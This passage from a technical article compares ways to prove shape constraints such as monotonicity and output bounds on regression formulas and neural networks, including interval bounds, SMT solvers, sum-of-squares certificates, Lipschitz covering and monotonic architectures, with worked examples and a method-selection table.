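| 8/255 | Adversarial and interval bounds | 55.1% | 35.8% |

Adding interval bounds lowered ordinary accuracy by about 7 percentage points for the smaller changes and 23 points for the larger ones. The first network withstood a strong set of attacks on 73% of the test images, even though its certified accuracy was only 1.2%. For most of those images, the verifier could not produce a proof within ten minutes per image.

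De Palma's networks also learned from a "teacher" network that had undergone only adversarial training. The training loss penalized differences between their values in the last hidden layer and the teacher's. With ε = 2/255, this raised average ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. Melis and colleagues matched the teacher's output probabilities instead. Under the same training conditions, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points compared with matching the hidden values.

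Some of the apparent progress comes from better tuning. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the settings for four methods and compared whole Pareto fronts of ordinary and certified accuracy. At ε = 2/255, an older method that uses linear relaxation in the last step gained nearly 6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy over its best published result. At ε = 8/255, the methods performed about equally well, and plain interval training was among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered more. Similarly, CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that all the methods it tested reached about the same certified accuracy at ε = 8/255.

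Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers often choose settings using the test images. Choosing them on separate images always gave worse results, so many published accuracies are probably too high.

These figures come from tiny boxes around single images, so they don't measure how much accuracy a network would lose under a shape constraint. If the true relationship is monotonic, a network can in principle satisfy the constraint without losing accuracy. Any loss would then come from training difficulties or the width of the bounds, and it is worth measuring by training the same network with and without the penalty.

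### When to check every candidate

It makes sense to start with an unconstrained search and check only the final models, using splitting or tighter bounds where needed. This may be enough when the data are clean and the correct formula is short. Constraints also did the most harm in the experiments under those conditions. If most of the final models fail the check, the constraints need to be part of the search.

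A check that runs on every candidate has to be fast. Haider and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 candidates per run, so a one-millisecond check would add about eight minutes to such a run and a one-minute check almost a year. They report that a plain interval check takes only slightly more computation than evaluating the formula at one data point, apart from building derivatives. Splitting, affine arithmetic and exact solvers are usually better kept for the final candidates.

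Given the experiments, during the search I would record how much a candidate violates the constraints instead of rejecting it, and I would combine interval bounds with samples.

The true largest violation is at least the largest sampled violation and at most the interval violation. For the valid formula x³ − 3x² + 4x, the sampled violation is 0 and the interval violation is 8. For the invalid formula (x − 1)³ − (x − 1), both are about 1. If the penalty weights the interval violation by 0.1 and the sampled violation by 0.9, the valid formula gets 0.8 and the invalid one about 1, so the valid formula ranks first. Kronberger and colleagues suggested this kind of combination as a next step in 2021.

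At the end of the search, the program can check the remaining candidates in order of increasing prediction error and stop at the first one it certifies. Refitting, rescaling or rounding that model's numbers afterwards requires a new check.

Interval bounds for a neural network need so little computation that they can be calculated at every training step. An exact verifier is better used after training, as in the loop that Liu and colleagues built around a mixed-integer solver.

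## When another method is the better choice

An interval check works best on a short formula with few inputs and slopes that stay clear of zero. It struggles when the lowest slope is exactly zero, when a formula repeats its inputs hundreds of times, or when a constraint compares outputs at two different points, as symmetry does. Other methods handle some of these cases better. All of those below except sampling prove the constraint when they succeed, but they accept different functions and fail in different ways:

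| Method | Functions it accepts | Growth in cost | Result of a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals with splitting | Any formula with interval rules | Up to exponential in the number of inputs | A violation at a tested point, or undecided pieces |
| Logical solver | Mainly formulas built from +, −, × and ÷ | Doubly exponential in the worst case | A violating input, or no answer in time |
| Sums of squares | Polynomials | Rises steeply with inputs and degree | No information |
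| Lipschitz covering | Functions whose slope changes at a limited rate | Exponential in the number of inputs | A point with a low or negative slope, or an uncovered region |
| Constraint built into the model | Only models of a special form | No check needed | Does not arise |
| Sampling | Anything a program can evaluate | Set by the user | A violating input |

### Solvers for logical formulas

A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver takes a list of equations and inequalities and looks for values that satisfy all of them. To check a constraint, the user asks for an input in the box that violates it. Any input the solver finds is a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the constraint is proved to hold everywhere in the box.

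For a polynomial in one variable, a solver can use the roots to decide whether the value is ever negative. A polynomial can change sign only at a root, so it is enough to test each root and one point in each interval between or beyond the roots. The running example's derivative, 3x² − 6x + 4, has no real roots and equals 4 at x = 0, so it is positive everywhere. The derivative 3x² − 6x + 3, which splitting could not certify, has one root, at x = 1. It equals 3 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so it is never negative. If the last term is 2.9999 instead, there are two roots close to x = 1, and testing a point between them gives a negative value. A solver that calculates with exact fractions also avoids rounding errors.

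With several variables, the general procedure eliminates one variable at a time. In the worst case, the number of pieces to test grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so this method suits formulas with only a few inputs.

Błądek and Krawiec (2019), in *Solving Symbolic Regression Problems with Formal Constraints*, built such a solver into an evolutionary search. They state monotonicity without derivatives, by requiring f(x₁) > f(x) whenever x₁ > x, so the check also works for functions with kinks and jumps. To check that a formula for the combined resistance of two parallel resistors is symmetric, the solver searches for resistances r₁ and r₂ where f(r₁, r₂) differs from f(r₂, r₁). Limits on the slope are less satisfactory, because a proof covers only the average slope over a step of 10⁻⁶, which can differ slightly from the derivative.

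Their search learns from each failure:

1. The program scores candidates on a set of tests, which at first contains only the training data.
2. It sends a candidate to the solver only if the candidate passes a large enough share of the tests.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program adds that input to the tests.
4. Later candidates score better if their output at that input satisfies the constraint.

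A counterexample usually has no single correct output, so the program stores only the input and uses the solver to check whether each new candidate's output for that input is acceptable. An undecided interval check doesn't give the search a counterexample to test new candidates against.

On several measures, the method in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression With Formal Constraints* (Błądek and Krawiec, 2023) outperformed standard regression algorithms that ignore constraints. Its performance on harder problems is less clear. Kronberger and colleagues left the three benchmark problems from the 2019 paper out of their own comparison because they had solved them easily in preliminary runs.

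*Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge* (2020) criticises solver-based checking because the queries take a lot of computation and current solvers don't fully support functions such as sine and exp. It also warns that a solver can wrongly report that a constraint holds or that it is violated. An exact procedure for polynomials shouldn't make either error, so the warning probably applies to software faults and approximations. The paper instead proposes an optimistic check at a finite set of points.

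### Sums of squares

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can never be negative. The completed square from earlier is an example:

3x² − 6x + 4 = 3(x − 1)² + 1.

A program can find such an expression without knowing how to complete the square. It lists terms, here 1 and x, and writes the polynomial as a weighted sum of their products, with the weights in a symmetric matrix Q. For this derivative, the rows of Q are (4, −3) and (−3, 3), which give 4·1·1 − 3·1·x − 3·x·1 + 3·x·x. Q is *positive semidefinite* if Σᵢ Σⱼ Qᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ is zero or more for every list of numbers v. In that case, a standard factorisation of Q turns the polynomial into a sum of squares.

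Many matrices represent the same higher-degree polynomial. For example, with the terms 1, x and x², x² can come from x·x or 1·x². *Semidefinite programming*, a standard type of optimisation, searches all these matrices for a positive semidefinite one.

A constraint often has to hold only on a box. The program then multiplies the sums of squares by factors that are non-negative there. On [0, 2], both x and 2 − x qualify, and they give exact proofs of the running example's output range:

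- f(x) = x·((x − 1.5)² + 1.75), so f(x) ≥ 0
- 4 − f(x) = (2 − x)·((x − 0.5)² + 1.75), so f(x) ≤ 4.

The identity proves the lower limit directly, including at x = 0, where the limit holds with equality and splitting was difficult. But semidefinite solvers use rounded numbers, so a strict proof requires recovering an exact identity from the approximate one. This is hardest when the polynomial touches zero, because there is no margin for rounding error.

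A failed search for a sum-of-squares certificate does not prove that the polynomial is negative anywhere, and it gives no counterexample. For example, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, but it is not a sum of squares of polynomials. Every polynomial that is strictly positive on a box has a certificate that uses the box's bounds, though the certificate may need terms of very high degree.

The main advantage of this method is in fitting. A polynomial's derivatives are linear in its coefficients, so the program can search for the coefficients and the certificate together. This search is a convex problem, so every local optimum is also global. Shape-constrained fitting is NP-hard, and the method avoids that difficulty by requiring a certificate of limited degree, which excludes some valid polynomials.

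In the 2021 experiment, Kronberger and colleagues compared polynomials fitted this way with the three evolutionary searches. The polynomials had significantly lower test errors than any of the constrained searches, and they were the best constrained models on all four real data sets. On static friction, their median error was 1.8%, compared with 7.8% for the best constrained search and 4.5% for the best unconstrained one. The method needed only one run per problem because it is deterministic.

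The polynomials did less well on some formulas with varying denominators. On one physics formula with a squared difference in its denominator, their error without noise was 7.8%, compared with 2.1% for the simplest constrained search. On the aluminium data, their error was 19.5%, lower than that of any constrained search but much higher than the 4.7% of the unconstrained search with fitted numbers.

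The polynomials were also very long. A full polynomial of degree d in n inputs has (n + d choose n) terms. The problems had five inputs on average, and some needed degree 8. With five inputs and degree 8, a full polynomial has 1,287 terms, while the tree-based searches were limited to 50 symbols. An engineer can't usefully read a polynomial that long, and plain interval arithmetic would give very wide bounds on it, so the sum-of-squares certificate is essential here.

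A less flexible model can be much easier to constrain. Cuesta, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2025), in *On leveraging constrained smooth additive regression models for global optimization*, fit a sum of smooth piecewise polynomial curves, one for each input. The slope in each input depends on that input alone, so each constraint involves only one variable. An additive model like this can't represent interactions, such as friction falling faster with pressure when the disc is hot. The constraints also apply only over the range of the observed data.

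### Covering the box with evaluated points

Sampling can't prove a constraint by itself, but it can if we know how fast the function may change between samples. A function g is *L-Lipschitz* if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. If g(p) is positive, then at any other point x,

g(x) ≥ g(p) − L·‖x − p‖,

where ‖x − p‖ is the distance from p. The right-hand side is positive whenever that distance is less than **g(p)/L**. One evaluation therefore certifies a whole ball around p, and a set of balls that covers the box proves that g is positive everywhere.

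For the running example, let g be the derivative 3x² − 6x + 4. Its own derivative, 6x − 6, lies between −6 and 6 on [0, 2], so L = 6. Five evaluations are enough:

| Point p | g(p) | Radius g(p)/6 | Certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.667 | up to 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 1.1875 | 0.198 | 0.552 to 0.948 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.833 to 1.167 |
| 1.25 | 1.1875 | 0.198 | 1.052 to 1.448 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.667 | from 1.333 |

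The intervals overlap, so the slope is positive throughout the box.

*A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) turns this idea into an algorithm called LipVor. When the function has several inputs, it is hard to tell directly whether a set of balls covers a box, so LipVor divides the box into *Voronoi cells*. Each cell is the part of the box closer to one evaluated point than to any other. If the corner of each cell furthest from its evaluated point lies within that point's certified radius, the balls cover the box. Otherwise, LipVor evaluates the furthest corner of a cell that isn't fully covered and repeats the test.

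The number of evaluations has an upper limit. Suppose every value so far is at least some ε > 0. Each radius is then at least ε/L, so each new point is at least that far from all the earlier ones. Balls of half that radius around the points don't overlap, and only a limited number fit into the available space. For a box with n sides of length 1, the limit is

N ≤ (1 + ε/L)ⁿ / Vₙ(ε/2L),

where Vₙ(r) is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius r. If L is ten times ε, this gives 11 evaluations for one input, 154 for two, about 47,000 for four and about 14 billion for eight. The growth is not just a weakness of the formula. If the slope is close to ε everywhere, covering an eight-dimensional box takes at least 24 million balls, wherever the points are.

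In practice, LipVor can need far fewer iterations than the upper limit. Polo-Molina and colleagues trained a network to score job candidates from four test results. A higher result on any test should never lower the score. LipVor certified all four constraints after 423 iterations, while the formula gives a limit of about 34,000.

In another test, a network with ten hidden tanh neurons predicted the temperature of a rod from position and time. The ends of the rod warmed steadily, so the temperature should always rise with time. LipVor found a counterexample after 22 iterations. After 700, it had certified 66.2% of the domain and found 36 counterexamples. The researchers retrained the network with a penalty at those points. LipVor certified the new version after 581 iterations, and accuracy on the test data improved slightly. But LipVor counts any point with a slope below ε as a counterexample,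 so the user must check that the slope there is negative before rejecting a model.

The proof depends on L, an upper limit on how fast each partial derivative can change. For a network, Polo-Molina and colleagues calculate L by combining the sizes of the weight matrices. This limit can become very loose in deep networks, which makes every ball smaller. The method also needs smooth activations such as tanh, because the slope of a ReLU network jumps. The mixed-integer test described earlier instead needs piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU.

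If the formula is available, the mean value form is usually the better choice. It uses the same principle as LipVor but calculates new derivative bounds for each box instead of using one value of L for the whole domain. Lipschitz covering is more useful for a program that can be run but not easily analysed, provided someone can justify L.

A comparison in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) illustrates how running time grows with the number of variables, although its task was to prove that a simulated system stays safe. On a population model with two variables, a Lipschitz-based method used a million samples and finished in 86 seconds, but with three variables it did not finish within 12 hours.

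### Models that cannot break the constraint

A designer can also choose a model that satisfies the constraint whatever parameter values training produces. For monotonicity, the simplest choice is a network with no negative weights and activation functions that never decrease. Raising an input then can't lower any neuron's value, including the output. Inputs without a constraint may have negative weights in the first layer.

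This restricts what the network can represent. Alavi and colleagues note that with ReLU activations, such a network is always convex, so it can't rise and then level off. The two-neuron network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) has this shape, but it needs a negative weight. Adding the concave activation min(0, z) removes this limitation. The same function can then be written as 1 + min(0, ReLU(x + 1) − 1), which has no negative weights.

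A *lattice* model stores output values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. With two inputs in [0, 1] and corner values a, b, c and d, it is

f(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)·a + x(1 − y)·b + (1 − x)y·c + xy·d.

Its slope in x is (1 − y)(b − a) + y(d − c), which lies between b − a and d − c. The output therefore never falls as x rises if and only if b ≥ a and d ≥ c, and training can enforce these two inequalities directly. The earlier function x + y − 2.5xy has corner values a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and d = −0.5, so comparing d with c reveals the violation without any search.

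The number of stored values limits this method. The COMPAS model has 13 inputs, so it needs 8,192 corner values, or about 1.6 million with three grid points per input. Larger models therefore combine many small lattices that each use a few inputs, which restricts the interactions they can represent.

Alavi and colleagues introduced *max-monotone networks* in November 2026. Each network has several branches. A branch takes the largest of several weighted sums of the inputs, or just the largest input, and passes it through a small network of one variable. The output is the smallest branch value. All the weights on the inputs and in the small networks are non-negative, and taking a maximum or minimum preserves monotonicity, so the whole network is monotonic. Taking the minimum also allows it to be non-convex. They prove that these networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function with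 bounded slopes on a box as closely as desired.

Alavi and colleagues used max-monotone networks to learn safety certificates, functions that separate a system's starting states from its unsafe ones. Training produced a valid certificate in 62 seconds for a population model with 2,000 variables and in 542 seconds for a traffic model with 1,000. Two other designs, a network with non-negative weights and an older one based on minima and maxima, failed to produce a certificate within 12 hours. Alavi and colleagues caution that these designs may still be able to represent one. The systems also had to be monotonic, and the experiments don't show how well max-monotone networks fit noisy measurements.

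A *mixed-monotone network*, from October 2026, is designed for output limits and doesn't have to be monotonic. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, subtract one monotonic network, Φ₋, from another, Φ₊. On a box with lowest corner l and highest corner u, the output lies in

[Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u), Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l)].

This takes only two evaluations of each part, however many inputs there are. Leaving an input out of Φ₋ also makes the whole network monotonic in that input.

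The width of the enclosure depends on how the network divides the function between its two parts. The function 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2] rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its true range has width 1. Writing it as x − 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives the enclosure [−2, 2], while min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1]. No division gives a narrower enclosure than the second, because the width must be at least the total rise plus the total fall, which is 2 here. A function that rises and falls repeatedly can therefore have an enclosure wider than its range even with the best division.

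Fingerhut and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the enclosure's width to the training loss. In one test, this reduced the width from 1.82 to 1.004 times the sampled range without reducing accuracy. A much larger penalty lowered R², the share of the outputs' variation that the model explains, from 0.985 to 0.939. Across their main benchmarks, R² was at most 0.011 below that of ordinary networks.

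For mixed-monotone networks with eight layers, the enclosure was 5% wider than the sampled range and took about 0.2 milliseconds to compute. On the same networks, CROWN's enclosure was 26% wider than the sampled range and took 54 milliseconds. The design does badly in shallow networks. With two layers, the enclosure was 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, compared with 1.08 times for zonotopes on an ordinary network. Interval bound propagation gives the same bounds on mixed-monotone networks but more slowly, so the improvement comes from designing and training the network to suit interval arithmetic.

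### Choosing a method

The numbers of inputs below are rough guides, since a wide margin or a simple structure can make a much larger check feasible. If the constraint compares two points, as symmetry does, a logical solver is the first method to try for any formula it accepts. For a new model, a built-in constraint is worth considering before training, because changing the architecture later means training again from the start.

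| Kind of model | Number of inputs | What the user needs | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short formula with functions such as log or sine | Up to about 10 | Proof | Intervals with splitting |
| Short polynomial or ratio of polynomials | Up to about 3 | Proof or counterexample | Logical solver |
| Polynomial still to be fitted | Up to about 10 | Proof | Sums of squares during fitting |
| ReLU network with up to a few hundred neurons | Up to about 15 | Proof or counterexample | Mixed-integer test |
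| Small tanh network | Up to about 4 | Proof or counterexample | Derivative bounds with splitting, or Lipschitz covering |
| Program that can only be run, with a justified L for its slope | Up to about 4 | Proof or counterexample | Lipschitz covering |
| Large network still to be trained | Any | Proof of monotonicity | Monotonic architecture |
| Large network already trained | Many | Proof | Linear relaxation with splitting, or retraining with a monotonic architecture |
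| Any differentiable model | Any | Counterexample | Search for the lowest slope, then evaluate the model there |
| Any model | Any | Only evidence | Random samples, with the confidence limit stated |
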